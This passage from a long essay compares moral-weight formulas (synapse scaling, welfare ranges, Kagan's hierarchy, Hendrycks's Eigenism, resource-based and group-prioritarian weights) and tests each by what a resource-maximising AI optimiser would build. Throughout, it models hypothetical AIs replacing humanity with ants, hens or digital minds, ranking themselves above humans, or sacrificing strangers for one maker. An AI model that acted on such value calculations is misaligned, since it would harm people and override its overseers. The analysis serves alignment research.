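| Logarithm (14 against 8) | 1.75 | Ants ahead, 5.7 million to 1 |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 1,000 | Ants ahead, 10,000 to 1 |
| In proportion (a = 1) | 1 million | Ants ahead, 10 to 1 |
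| Break-even (a = 7/6) | 10 million | Level |
| a = 1.5 | 1 billion | Humans ahead, 100 to 1 |

Dearnaley tried the logarithm because the performance of artificial neural networks tends to rise by a similar amount with each doubling in size, but found that it hardly helps.

Tomasik also considers giving each animal a fixed amount of value as an individual, plus an amount that depends on its brain. He would set the fixed part so that one human's suffering counts as much as that of perhaps thousands of insects. At 5,000 ants to a human, the ants are still ahead by 2,000 to 1. Any fixed amount per individual, however small, eventually favours tiny beings, because the resources each one needs can keep shrinking while the fixed amount stays the same. Tomasik doubts the formula, since it would make a bacterium worth nearly as much as an insect.

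The result for proportional weights is much less secure than the others, because the ants' ten-to-one lead is small when both inputs are rough guesses. If a human needed only 500,000 times an ant's resources, the break-even power would fall to about 0.95, and proportional weights would favour humans by 2 to 1. Weights that rise more slowly, such as the square root, favour ants with either resource figure.

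Raising the exponent above break-even does not make humans safe. If the resources a brain needs also follow a power law, the value per unit of resources either rises or falls steadily with brain size. An optimiser would therefore fill the world with either the smallest brains that count or the largest it could build, and humans are neither. Tomasik points out that the steepest formulas have strange results even among humans, because a person with very slightly more neurons than everyone else could outweigh all of them together. Weights proportional to resource use avoid favouring either end, but they no longer estimate anyone's capacity for welfare.

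### The same test with published weights

The Moral Weight Project's ranges can replace the synapse formula for a chicken and a bee. Resting energy use is a reasonable first measure of the resources. Kleiber's law, a rule of thumb in physiology, puts it at about 3.4 watts times body mass in kilograms to the power of three quarters. The table applies this formula to a 70-kilogram human, a 2-kilogram chicken and a 0.1-gram bee, and uses the medians from the first set of estimates.

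| Being | Weight | Resting energy use | Value per watt (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 82 watts | 1 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 5.7 watts | 4.8 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0.0034 watts | About 1,700 |

The optimiser would choose bees over humans. Kleiber's law fits insects poorly, since cold-blooded animals use less energy at rest than it predicts and a flying bee uses far more. But even if a bee needed a hundred times as much energy as estimated, it would still provide 17 times as much capacity for welfare per unit of energy as a human.

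The comparison is closer for chickens, which outweigh humans only if their weight is above 0.07. The published range is 0.002 to 0.869. Rethink Priorities suggests that rejecting hedonism would justify cutting their weight by about two thirds at most, which would leave chickens ahead by 1.6 to 1. Cutting it by a factor of ten would put humans ahead by 2 to 1.

The possibility that a bee's weight is zero does little to protect humans if the optimiser maximises expected value. There is a 50 per cent chance that the weight is at least 0.071 and a 5 per cent chance that it is at least 0.461, so the average must be at least 0.055. Even that minimum gives bees a lead over humans of about 1,300 to 1.

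The assumption that pleasure and pain are symmetrical also matters more here than in a charity's budget. A welfare range is the distance between a being's worst and best possible welfare, but only the best matters to an optimiser creating happy beings. Rethink Priorities imagines a case in which human welfare runs from 0 to 100 and a chicken's from −9 to 1. The chicken's range is still a tenth of a human's, but its best life is worth only a hundredth as much. With those numbers, humans at their best would produce about seven times as much welfare per watt as chickens. If small animals can suffer much more than they can enjoy, published ranges overstate how much welfare the optimiser could produce by creating them.

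The published ranges don't cover ants, but we can guess at their weight. In a comment on Brobin's post, Vasco Grilo reports that the book's ranges closely fit a formula in which weight is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power of 0.188. If the same relationship holds for synapses, one human counts for about 13 ants, and ants collectively outweigh humans by roughly 745,000 to 1.

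*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* extends the formula to microbes. It argues that, on the project's own assumptions, microorganisms matter more than nematode worms, which matter more than humans and farmed animals. According to the post, Fischer thinks the method does not apply to silkworms or anything simpler. This limit is sensible for a research project, but an optimiser still needs a number for the beings below it.

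### Probability of sentience as a multiplier

Doubt about whether an animal is sentient lowers its expected weight, but seldom enough to matter here. If ants have a 30 per cent chance of being sentient, their lead falls from ten million to three million. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for a probability below 1 per cent for the invertebrates it studied, and even 1 per cent would leave ants with a lead of 100,000.

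Multiplying by the probability of sentience lets an optimiser act before it knows whether an animal is sentient. If sentience is a matter of fact that research can settle, a very capable optimiser would have strong reason to find out before it filled a planet with ants. The probability would then move close to 0 or close to 1, and in the first case the ants would drop out of the calculation. But the physical facts may not determine which states count as suffering, which would make part of the question moral. Shiller (2024) describes this possibility in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* and attributes it to Tomasik and the researcher Carl Shulman. In that case, research could not remove all of the uncertainty, and the optimiser would need a way to average over moral views.

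### The two-envelopes problem

Averaging over moral views can easily mislead us. In Tomasik's example, we can spare either one human or two elephants from the same temporary pain. He uses an old, mistaken estimate that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, which keeps the arithmetic simple. We give a 50 per cent chance each to the view that every animal counts equally and the view that an animal's weight is proportional to its number of neurons.

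If helping the human counts as 1, helping the two elephants is worth 2 on the first view and 1/2 on the second. The average is 1.25, so we should help the elephants. If helping the two elephants counts as 1 instead, helping the human is worth 1/2 on the first view and 2 on the second. The average is again 1.25, so we should help the human.

The name comes from an older puzzle about two envelopes of money, one with twice as much as the other. Whichever envelope you hold, a similar calculation seems to show that the other is worth 25 per cent more. In both cases, averaging ratios favours whatever is not used as the unit. *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* illustrates this with two identical charities, each of which has an independent, even chance of producing 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar. On average, each is 250.5 times as good as the other, even though the average difference between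 them is zero.

An optimiser's choice of unit can determine who exists. Suppose it gives equal probability to two rows of the table above, one in which a human counts as much as one ant and one in which a human counts as much as a billion ants. If a human's value is fixed at 1, an ant's is either 1 or a billionth, which averages about 0.5, and ants yield 5 million times as much expected value as humans per unit of resources. If an ant's value is fixed at 1 instead, with the same probabilities, a human's is either 1 or a billion, which averages about 500 million, and humans yield 50 times as much as ants.

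Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved if the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose we care about one measurable thing, such as the activity of certain pleasure centres, and we know its value in humans but not yet in elephants. Then we can take averages, because there is a single scale on which the value of human happiness is known. If the uncertainty is moral, each view has its own scale, and there is no fixed way to convert between them. Multiplying every number in the proportional view by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations but makes that view dominate the average.

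### Proposed solutions

Researchers at Rethink Priorities argue that welfare should be measured in human units. Shiller says we know our own pain directly, whatever turns out to be true about neurons: "Prick your finger: that's how bad a pricked finger feels." Learning more about chickens can change our estimate of how their pain compares with ours, but not how bad ours is. He adds that the Moral Weight Project assumes one moral theory, hedonism, and that its only uncertainty is the factual question of which traits indicate intense feelings. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules, who was previously sceptical of comparisons between species, also concludes that the human unit is the right one. He acknowledges that fixing this unit tends to favour animals.

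Commenters on Shiller's post imagined a human and an intelligent alien, each unsure how the other's welfare compares with their own. If the human holds the value of human welfare fixed, they will conclude that aliens matter more on average, while an alien who reasons in the same way will conclude that humans matter more. Lukas Finnveden added that someone who had forgotten what all experience was like would have no reason to prefer either, and so would accept a penny to favour humans. After feeling some human experiences, whatever they were like, the same person would pay two pennies to switch back, and so would predictably lose money. Shiller accepts that this is a little weird, but argues that the human and the alien can reasonably disagree because they have different evidence. St. Jules answers that humans are never in the forgetful person's position, because we have all felt things before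 we start to theorise.

He adds that an AI could be in that position. This is a serious gap in the proposal as a guide for an optimiser, because a system that has never felt pain cannot set its unit by introspection. Its designers would have to specify the human unit, and their choice could decide whether the resulting world contains humans or ants.

Setting the human unit is also harder when hedonism is in doubt. *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* argues that the value of saving a human life depends heavily on the moral theory, since much of it comes from people's wish to live. It gives a toy example with a 50 per cent chance that hedonism is true. If it is, helping humans is worth 1 and helping animals is worth 500. If it isn't, the figures are 1,000 and 1. The expected value of helping humans is then 500.5, against 250.5 for helping animals, even though helping animals is worth 500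 times as much under hedonism. St. Jules accepts that a single human unit doesn't cover such cases, and suggests measuring everything separately against several human reference points, such as a particular pleasure or a particular desire.

Tomasik prefers a "moral parliament", which needs no common unit. Each view is a faction that bargains with the others and uses its share of resources for its own projects. In the example above, one faction would create ants and the other humans, so both species would survive.

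Another option is to rescale each view so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. In the elephant case, the worst outcome is that all three are hurt and the best is that none are. Helping the elephants goes two thirds of the way from worst to best on the equal view and one third on the proportional view. Helping the human goes one third of the way on the equal view and two thirds on the proportional view. Both options average 1/2, so the rule ranks them equally. In the case of humans and ants, with an empty world at 0, an all-ant world scores about 0.505 and an all-human world about 0.500. A slight rise in the probability of the view that favours humans would reverse this ranking.

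The philosopher Will MacAskill objects that some theories have no best or worst outcome. This objection is weaker for an optimiser with limited resources, which always has a best available outcome. Tomasik objects that if someone is unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals on Earth, the rule will probably favour selfishness, because it is much easier to get one individual close to its best.

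Shiller suggests matching theories at the points where they agree. If two theories value pleasure for the same reasons, and one of them also values autonomy, pleasure can serve as the common unit. This works for closely related theories. It wouldn't connect the view that every animal counts equally with the view that neurons are what matters, unless both gave some particular experience the same value for the same reasons.

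### Giving every being the same range

The 0-to-1 rule can also apply to beings instead of moral views. It sets each being's worst state to 0 and its best to 1, so every welfare range has the same length. Dearnaley rescaled the welfare of ants and humans in much the same way, to rule out utility monsters. The rule also appeals to people who think the feelings of different species cannot be compared, because it requires no facts about how intense those feelings are.

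Welfare ranges could also in fact be equal. Rethink Priorities' *Broadening Our Moral Circles* calls the finding that some species can have about as much welfare as humans the "Equality Result", and warns against dismissing research because it points that way. Faria (2024), reviewing Tatjana Višak's book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, says that anyone assessing how we treat animals must first determine whether capacities are equal or vary. A designer who sets all ranges to the same length has skipped this step.

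Normalising favours small animals because it removes any advantage that a larger brain might bring but still counts the extra resources it needs. In the synapse formula, normalising sets a to 0, which gives ants their full advantage of ten million to one. In the basic model, if 100 and 10 are the highest welfare a human and a hen can reach, normalising raises the hen's 10 to 100. Her value per unit of resources rises from 0.9 to 9, while the human's stays at 1.

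The rule also changes what an optimiser would build. If a creature could feel only very faint discomfort and very faint relief, the rule would still give it a welfare range as long as everyone else's, so keeping it faintly relieved would count for as much as the best possible human life. Removing the rest of its mind would reduce the resources it needs without lowering its score. An optimiser following this rule would therefore keep simplifying its creatures as long as they could still feel anything.

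## Weighting by moral status or closeness

The rules considered so far give a unit of welfare the same value whoever has it, but differ in how much welfare they assume each being can have. Two other approaches give equal amounts of welfare different values. Shelly Kagan's approach gives more weight to beings with higher moral status. Eigenism, a theory that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published in June 2026, gives more weight to beings that are more closely connected to whoever is doing the weighing. In these approaches, a being's moral weight represents its status or its connectedness, and its capacity for welfare is counted separately.

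### Kagan's hierarchy

*For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* summarizes Kagan's 2019 book *How to Count Animals, more or less*. Kagan calls Singer's position unitarianism and his own hierarchy, because his ranks people above animals and some animals above others. His basic argument is that the features that make a being matter come in degrees, so unless something prevents it, we should expect beings with more of those features to matter more.

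Sebo's review *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan* (2019) lists four things that raise a being's status in this theory. Two are its capacity for well-being and its capacity for agency, meaning the ability to set and pursue goals. The third is potential, which gives a being some credit now for a higher status it could have later. The fourth, which Kagan calls modal status, belongs to a being that could have had a higher status if its past had been different. Kagan ranks a human with a severe cognitive impairment above an animal with the same mental abilities because that human could have been a person, his word for an advanced agent. One formula he considers multiplies a being's welfare by its status, as the basic model multiplies u by w.

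Potential and modal status separate humans from animals only while what an animal can become is limited. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a "supervitamin" and starts writing poetry, and he would give it the same status as us. If an optimiser could do this to any dog, every dog would be a potential person.

Kagan's central argument against equal status concerns fairness. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Suppose the value of a life rises with the square root of its welfare, and a human has a welfare of 100 and a mouse has 1. A small gain is then worth ten times as much in the mouse as in the human. Kagan reaches similar results with four principles of fair distribution, as Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) explain in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*. If animals had equal status, people would have to spend almost all their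 effort on improving animals' lives, because animals typically have less welfare than people. Kagan thinks this demands too much. A hierarchy of moral status avoids the problem. If the mouse has a tenth of the human's status, the two gains are equally valuable.

An optimiser that simply adds up welfare does not face this problem, because it gives no priority to the worse off. For people who reject principles of fair distribution, Kagan appeals to a more direct intuition. If a person and an animal both need help and have the same amount of well-being at stake, he is inclined to think it better to help the person.

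### The critics

Sebo thinks that all beings with any moral standing have it equally. He distrusts Kagan's contrary intuitions because we notice happiness more easily in humans than in other animals, and we blame an animal's limits on its nature when they may come from the conditions it lives in. As in his argument about ants, he also suspects self-interest and bias towards our own species. Kagan could reply that we should correct for this by giving animals more weight than our intuitions suggest, but Sebo thinks our sense of how much more to give has the same bias. Some of our preference for humans may come from facts unrelated to status, such as knowing better how to help them. These are good reasons to shrink the gap in status between a human and a fish. Sebo's view that there is no gap at all depends more on his confidence in the principle of equal consideration than on the evidence of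 bias.

In an online comment, Nicolas Delon objects that the hierarchy counts a being's capacity for welfare twice. If a hen has a tenth of a human's capacity, and status is proportional to capacity, the best hen life counts a hundredth as much as the best human life. Kagan does this deliberately, but the second discount needs its own justification. The case in which equal amounts of well-being are at stake is meant to provide one, so Sebo's doubts about that case are especially important.

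Brouwer and van der Deijl reject the claim that equal status demands too much, and they also object to the role Kagan gives agency. Kagan thinks a machine with beliefs and desires, such as the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could matter morally even if it felt nothing. He defines desires by how they make a being behave, but by that kind of definition, a thermostat arguably wants the room to be warm, and moss wants to grow away from the sun. Kagan told them he would require more complex representations than a thermostat has, but they doubt anyone can draw a principled line. If designers set the line too low, an optimiser could fill the world with simple programs that have easily satisfied desires and no experiences.

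### How steep the hierarchy must be

Kagan does not put numbers on his levels, but the comparison of energy use in the previous section shows how low they would have to be for humans to come out ahead. At equal status, chickens led humans by 4.8 to 1 and bees led humans by about 1,700 to 1. A chicken's status would therefore have to be below about 0.2 of a human's, and a bee's below about 0.0006. At a tenth of human status, bees would still lead by about 170 to 1.

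A discount as steep as 0.0006 is hard to derive from Kagan's theory. He calls our treatment of animals a moral horror and says they count for far more than we acknowledge. Sebo reads him as rejecting any strong hierarchy that gives people much more weight than animals. A milder hierarchy would protect humans only if small animals had much less capacity for welfare than the published estimates suggest. For example, if capacity is proportional to the number of synapses, the total for all ants is only ten times the total for all humans, and humans would outweigh ants if each human had just over ten times an ant's status.

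### Beings above humans

Hierarchy has a more serious problem as a way of protecting humans. If greater capacities give a human higher status than a hen, a being with still greater capacities should have higher status than a human. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient" and distinguishes it from a "super-beneficiary", which is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A super-patient need not be efficient or especially happy, because its interests count for more than ours even when they are no stronger.

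Suppose that, in the basic model, a new digital mind has the same welfare as a human, 100, but needs 200 units of resources instead of 100. At equal status, its value per unit of resources is 0.5 and the human's is 1, so the optimiser keeps the humans. If the new mind has a status of 3, its value per unit rises to 1.5, and the optimiser creates 5,000 of these minds in place of 10,000 humans. It would then look for designs that raise status further without using many more resources.

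Kagan finds the possibility of superior beings humbling but acceptable, partly, Sebo reports, because they would still have strong duties to us. That may reassure someone who expects to live alongside such beings, but an AI that only maximises status-weighted welfare would not act on such duties.

A designer could prevent this outcome by capping moral status at the human level. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people think humans have a "full moral status" that nothing can exceed. The best support for this idea may be that most of us think ordinary adults have exactly the same status, even though they differ in intelligence and self-control. If those differences don't matter once someone is a person, perhaps larger ones don't either.

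Kagan finds a cap of this kind hard to justify. Status would have to rise with capacity across the animal kingdom, then stop rising in the range where normal humans fall. He cannot see what is special about that range, and adds that status might start to rise again beyond it. A defender of the cap could look for a property that people have, that animals lack, and that nobody could have to a greater degree. According to Sebo's review, Kagan doubts that any such property exists.

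His own explanation of human equality relies on the limits of the people who have to follow moral rules. We could not reliably sort beings into dozens of levels, so he expects the best rules to have about six. One might cover persons, another dolphins and great apes, and the lowest insects and spiders. All ordinary adults would share a level because we can't judge their capacities well enough to divide them further. But he allows for extra levels if we meet superior beings, and for more levels overall if moral agents are better judges than he assumes. A very capable AI would be a better judge. If it applied this reasoning to its own abilities, it could give each human a slightly different status and put itself above them all.

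A cap is therefore easier to defend as a precaution than as a moral truth. It also limits only w, so humans would still be exposed to super-beneficiaries even if it protected them from super-patients. For example, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If those minds had the same status and welfare as humans, they would produce 120 times as much value per unit of energy.

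### Eigenism

In Kagan's theory, a being's status is the same whoever is judging. Hendrycks gives this up. He designed Eigenism partly for AIs, which people can copy, pause and merge, so that it is unclear what an AI's survival consists in. He treats an agent's identity as a pattern of information, including memories, values and relationships, which other beings can carry to some degree. The agent judges an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare, weighted by how much of the agent's pattern each one carries:

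value for the agent = sum over all beings of c·u

Here u is still a being's welfare, and c is the being's connectedness to the agent. In the main version of the theory, c is the being's share of the information in the agent's pattern. Hendrycks calculates this share with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Beings that carry the same information split the credit for it equally.

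Suppose an agent's pattern contains 100 units of information. 60 exist only in the agent, and it shares the other 40 with a partner. The agent gets credit for the 60 and half of the 40, so its connectedness is 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the partner. If someone made an exact copy of the partner, three beings would share the 40 units. The agent's connectedness to itself would fall to about 0.73, and its connectedness to the partner and to the copy would be about 0.13 each.

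This division discounts redundant copies. If an AI makes 999 identical copies of itself, each of the 1,000 instances has a thousandth of the weight the original had. As long as they all have the same welfare, the total is unchanged. Hendrycks compares deleting the 999 copies to closing browser tabs.

Egoism and utilitarianism are limiting cases. An egoist gives itself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everyone the same connectedness, which Hendrycks writes as 1/N for a population of N. This matches total utilitarianism only if the population is fixed. If N differs between outcomes, the weighted sum is average welfare.

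An appendix to Hendrycks's paper estimates the weights for a typical person who has a spouse, a child and a close AI companion. These are some of the results:

| Being | Connectedness of each | Connectedness of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
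| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0022 |
| Foreign stranger | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0049 |
| Chicken or fish | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00036 |

Hendrycks calls the numbers illustrative because they rest on guesses about how many hours people spend together and how quickly the effects fade. For equal changes in welfare, the dog counts for more than three quarters as much as all 7.8 billion foreign strangers. One foreign stranger counts as much as about 6,700 chickens, and all 3.9 trillion chickens and fish together count for less than a tenth as much as the dog.

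### Whether Eigenism prevents replacement

Hendrycks argues that a community judging by this formula would not replace itself with a huge population of barely happy AIs. The newcomers would share only generic information with the community, such as its language and common knowledge. Let g be the share of the community's pattern that is generic in this way. However many newcomers arrive, their combined weight cannot exceed g, and the existing members lose whatever weight the newcomers gain. The change in value is therefore:

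g × (newcomers' share of the population) × (newcomers' welfare − existing members' welfare)

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 0.1, the existing members' welfare is 100 and the newcomers' welfare is 1. As the number of newcomers grows, the community's value falls from 100 towards 90.1. Under total utilitarianism, enough newcomers would outweigh any loss.

The formula removes the advantage that ants and digital minds that need few resources have in the basic model, which is that an optimiser can make so many of them. This makes replacing humans harder to justify, but Eigenism would still allow it if the newcomers were happy enough. If they took over completely and only the generic tenth of the pattern survived, the new world would be worth a tenth of their average welfare. It would be better than the old one if they were more than ten times as happy as the humans had been.

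### Adelstein's objections

In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* (July 2026), the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein objects first that similarity has no moral importance in itself. If two strangers are alike except that one shares your favourite colour, Eigenism gives you more reason to care about that one. If two alien species have equally rich lives, it favours the one whose brains are more like ours. Hendrycks says that common traits such as race make a negligible difference, because specific shared history dominates his estimates. Adelstein answers that such traits should make no difference at all. The formula cannot produce that result without a way to separate information that matters from information that doesn't.

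His second objection concerns copies. If Bob is being tortured, making a million copies of him in the same state adds almost nothing to the badness, because the copies share Bob's weight. This is the browser-tab argument applied to pain. It is the most worrying objection for an optimiser, because an AI following this rule could run any number of identical suffering minds and count them as one.

Third, Adelstein argues that Eigenism has the same problems as average utilitarianism. If everyone is miserable, creating many people who are slightly less miserable counts as an improvement because it shifts weight to them. In the formula above, if the existing members have a welfare of −100 and the newcomers −90, adding enough newcomers raises the value by almost 1, although every new life is terrible. Adding happy people also makes things worse if they are less happy than those already there. Eigenism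 can therefore imply that the first step in the proof of the Repugnant Conclusion is not an improvement, even though everyone already there becomes happier and many people with good lives join them. Adelstein thinks that rejecting this step is worse than accepting the conclusion.

He also finds the weights absurd. He calculates that they imply you matter 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger, though the figures in the table give about 900 billion. He says they would also make stubbing his toe much worse than a million chickens being tortured to death.

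One possible answer to the second and third objections is to drop the penalty for redundancy, which Hendrycks's paper says is not essential to Eigenism. Each copy of Bob could then count in full. But the penalty also stops a vast population of strangers from outweighing the existing community, so dropping it would bring back the problem Hendrycks wanted to solve. His later essay in AI Frontiers, *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), restates the theory as an alternative to utilitarianism but does not answer Adelstein's objections.

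### Whose standpoint the AI takes

Connectedness depends on the agent, so before an AI can maximise the sum of c·u, someone must decide whose pattern it should measure connectedness to.

If the AI weights welfare by its own closeness to others, humans may count for very little. Hendrycks warns that a single model serving hundreds of millions of people in much the same way has almost no connection to any of them, so it would lose nothing of itself by destroying them. It would have far more reason to care about an AI that shared its memories and values.

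The table gives a rough idea of what the AI would do if it took the standpoint of one of its makers. Raising that person's welfare by 1 adds 0.577 to the total, while lowering the welfare of all 7.8 billion foreign strangers by 100 each subtracts only 0.49. The AI would therefore do both if it had to do both or neither. Hendrycks gives other reasons not to harm strangers, such as blame and loss of standing, but these would matter less to an AI powerful enough to ignore other people's disapproval.

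Hendrycks wants public institutions to take the standpoint of a whole community. In his example, the mayor of Chicago should refuse to sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a blissful AI, because the mayor's duty is to the city. An AI with this standpoint would have strong reason to keep the community's members alive. How it treated outsiders and animals would depend on where its designers drew the community's boundary, and on how much those outside it had in common with the members.

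For AIs themselves, he proposes "identity engineering", in which each AI builds up a long private history with particular people until their welfare becomes part of its own interest. He hopes that many AIs with such ties would defend humanity together. This plan requires many AIs, none of which can overrule the rest. A single optimiser with a few close companions would have much stronger reason to protect them than to protect anyone else.

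Agent-relative weights can also bring AIs into conflict. Two optimisers that used the same version of Kagan's hierarchy would rank futures in the same order, whoever had built them, but two Eigenist optimisers that took the standpoints of people in different countries could disagree about almost everything. By Hendrycks's estimates, each Eigenist optimiser would give a stranger from its own culture about 12 times the weight of a foreigner. It would therefore have reason to take resources from the other's population even when this lowered total welfare.

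## Tying weights to resource use or giving each species a share

Several writers have proposed adjusting the weights, or how they combine, to stop an optimiser from giving everything to whichever kind of being yields the most value per unit of resources. Moral weight in these proposals multiplies welfare, as moral status does, but the designer mostly chooses it for the populations it produces rather than to estimate anything about the animal.

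### Weight in proportion to resource cost

Dearnaley would weight each animal by the resources it needs. One human needs about as many resources as ten million ants, so one human would count as much as ten million ants. He admits that this is a fudge factor with no moral intuition behind it.

In the basic model, the rule sets each weight so that w·u/r is the same for every species. With the earlier invented figures, this requires a weight of 0.625 for pigs and 0.1 for hens:

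| Species | Welfare per individual (u) | Resource cost (r) | Weight needed for a tie (w) | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Pigs | 40 | 25 | 0.625 | 1.0 |
| Hens | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Any world that uses all million units now scores 1,000,000, whether it contains 10,000 humans, a million hens or some of each. Replacing people with hens doesn't change the score, so any small advantage to either species decides which one the optimiser chooses. If better feed cuts the resources a hen needs from 1 unit to 0.99, the all-hen world scores 1 per cent more than an all-human world, and the optimiser replaces the humans with hens.

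Real animals need many different resources, so changes in scarcity can break the tie too. Dearnaley would list everything an average member of a species uses in its lifetime, including each chemical element, energy, space, and even peace and quiet. He would price each item by how scarce it is and add up the prices. A designer would have to do this for tens of millions of species, many of them undiscovered. Suppose a human's resources cost 100 (80 for energy and 20 for land) and a hen's cost 1 (0.2 for energy and 0.8 for land), so their weights are 100 and 1. If a new power source halves the price of energy, a human costs 60 and a hen 0.9. The old weights then favour humans, who get 1.67 units of weight per unit of cost, while hens get 1.11. If new land halves the price of land instead, the two figures are reversed and the old weights favour hens.

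The designer could have the system recalculate the weights whenever resource use changes. But then a medical advance that halved the resources needed to keep a person healthy would also halve that person's weight, so an optimiser would have no reason to look for such advances.

Economists have used weights like these for decades. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) describes the "Negishi weights" used in several leading climate models. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so adding up welfare without weights favors moving money from rich regions to poor ones. Negishi weights prevent this by giving the welfare of people in rich regions enough extra weight that no transfer raises the total. Some models recalculate the weights in every period so that this remains true. Critics object that the weights treat the welfare of the rich as more valuable,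 and that recalculating them distorts how much people in the model save.

The weights also affect decisions unrelated to transfers. When Lang gave everyone equal weight but still ruled out transfers, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 rose by about 15 per cent, mainly because Negishi weights count welfare in Africa, the region that climate change harms most, for less. Resource-based weights for animals would have similar side effects. An optimiser that counted an ant as a ten-millionth of a human would let nine million ants suffer to spare one person the same suffering, even if it had found that ants feel pain as intensely as people do.

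### An equal budget for each species

Dearnaley considers fairness between species the most respectable argument for resource-based weights. Earth can support far more ants than humans, so if every species had the same total weight, each ant's share would be tiny. He doesn't recommend applying this idea literally because of its effect on population sizes.

If a species has a fixed weight W and n members, each member gets W/n. The species then contributes W times its members' average welfare, so a hundred humans count for as much as ten billion with the same average welfare. Smaller populations leave more resources for each individual, so an optimiser would keep shrinking every species as long as the survivors became even slightly happier. If 10,000 people would have a welfare of 100 each, and 1,000 people sharing the same resources would have 101 each, the smaller population scores higher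 under this rule. Dearnaley reckons that the shrinking stops only when the population is so small that an accident could wipe it out.

The rule also rewards creating new species, a complication Dearnaley mentions but doesn't pursue. Each new species gets its own budget, so an optimiser could raise its score by breeding millions of species, each with a few small, contented members. A designer could restrict budgets to species that exist today, but would then have to decide when two populations, of beetles for example, count as one species.

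### Letting weight fall as numbers grow

Dearnaley therefore suggests something between a fixed weight per individual and a fixed weight per species. An individual's weight would fall as its species' population P grew, in proportion to P^(−k), where k is a small fraction.

To see what an optimiser would do with this rule, let n again stand for the population and let a be a base weight that the designer chooses for each species. Each member then has a weight of a·n^(−k). If every individual has the same fixed welfare, the optimiser's problem is:

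maximise the sum over species of a·n^(1−k), subject to the sum over species of r·n being no more than R.

One more individual adds about a·(1−k)·n^(−k) to the total and costs r. In the best world, the gain per unit of resources must be the same for every species, because otherwise the optimiser could do better by moving resources from one to another. So a·(1−k)·n^(−k)/r is the same for all of them, which gives:

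n is proportional to (a/r)^(1/k)

In theory, no species disappears entirely. But if humans and ants have the same base weight, ants still get most of the resources unless k is close to 1. The table assumes enough resources for 10 billion humans, which is about what all living humans and ants need according to Dearnaley's figures.

| k | Resources for ants against humans | Humans in the best world |
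|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^63 to 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 10 million to 1 | About 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 to 1 | About 10 million |
| 0.9 | 6 to 1 | About 1.4 billion |
| Just below 1 | About equal | About 5 billion |

The designer can correct this through the base weights. If the designer wants a target population P* for each species, and these populations together use up the available resources, setting a = r·(P*)^k makes (a/r)^(1/k) equal to P*, so the optimiser produces the planned populations. For 8 billion humans and 20 quadrillion ants, with k at 0.5, a human's base weight has to be about 6,300 times an ant's. But the designer can only find this ratio by working backwards from the populations, so the rule restates the designer's choice without justifying it.

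The choice is more stable if members of a species count for more as the species shrinks, a correction that Dearnaley points out is automatic. Under purely resource-based weights, a 10 per cent fall in the resources an ant needs would lead the AI to wipe out humanity. If k, which sets the strength of the correction, is 0.5, the same fall raises the number of ants per human by only 23 per cent. A small k gives much less protection. At 0.1 the number of ants per human nearly triples, and at 0.01 it rises about 38,000-fold.

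He also mentions a weight of 1 + K/P, where K is a large number. If welfare is fixed, a species of P members then contributes P + K, so each extra individual adds the same amount regardless of the species' size. The optimiser again favours a single species, but keeps a few members of every other species to gain K from each.

### Priority for worse-off groups

The philosopher Frank Hong offers a moral argument for a rule with much the same structure. He wants to show that someone who values only welfare can still object to replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries, and he does so by applying the idea of priority for the worse off to groups instead of individuals. In one of his examples, a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 unit each. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but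 building it seems worse if that means the end of the polar bears.

Hong calls the view Group Prioritarianism. For humans and super-beneficiaries, its formula is:

overall value = g(total welfare of humans) + g(total welfare of super-beneficiaries)

The function g rises more and more slowly, so a further gain counts for less the better off a group already is. Hong supposes that the resources for one human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being, so they would be 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being. If g is the square root, the best division gives the super-beneficiaries about 99.9 per cent of all resources and humans about 0.1 per cent.

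Humans keep that small share because the square root is very steep near zero. If each per cent of resources produces 1 unit of welfare for humans or 1,000 for super-beneficiaries, a world where super-beneficiaries have everything scores the square root of 100,000, or about 316. Giving humans 0.1 per cent of resources lowers the super-beneficiaries' part of the score by 0.16 and adds 0.32 for humans.

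If g is the logarithm instead, each group gets half. Doubling a group's welfare then adds the same amount to the total however efficient the group is, so efficiency doesn't affect the division. Adding up logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the groups' welfare together, which economists call Nash welfare. According to *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024), this rule is a common way to balance a high total against an equal distribution.

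Humanity's share therefore ranges from a thousandth to a half depending on the curve, and Hong doesn't argue for a particular curve. With a power function such as the square root, his formula is the same as Dearnaley's intermediate rule, except that it uses a group's total welfare instead of its headcount. If ants and humans have equal welfare, the square root again leaves room for about 1,000 people.

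### What counts as a group

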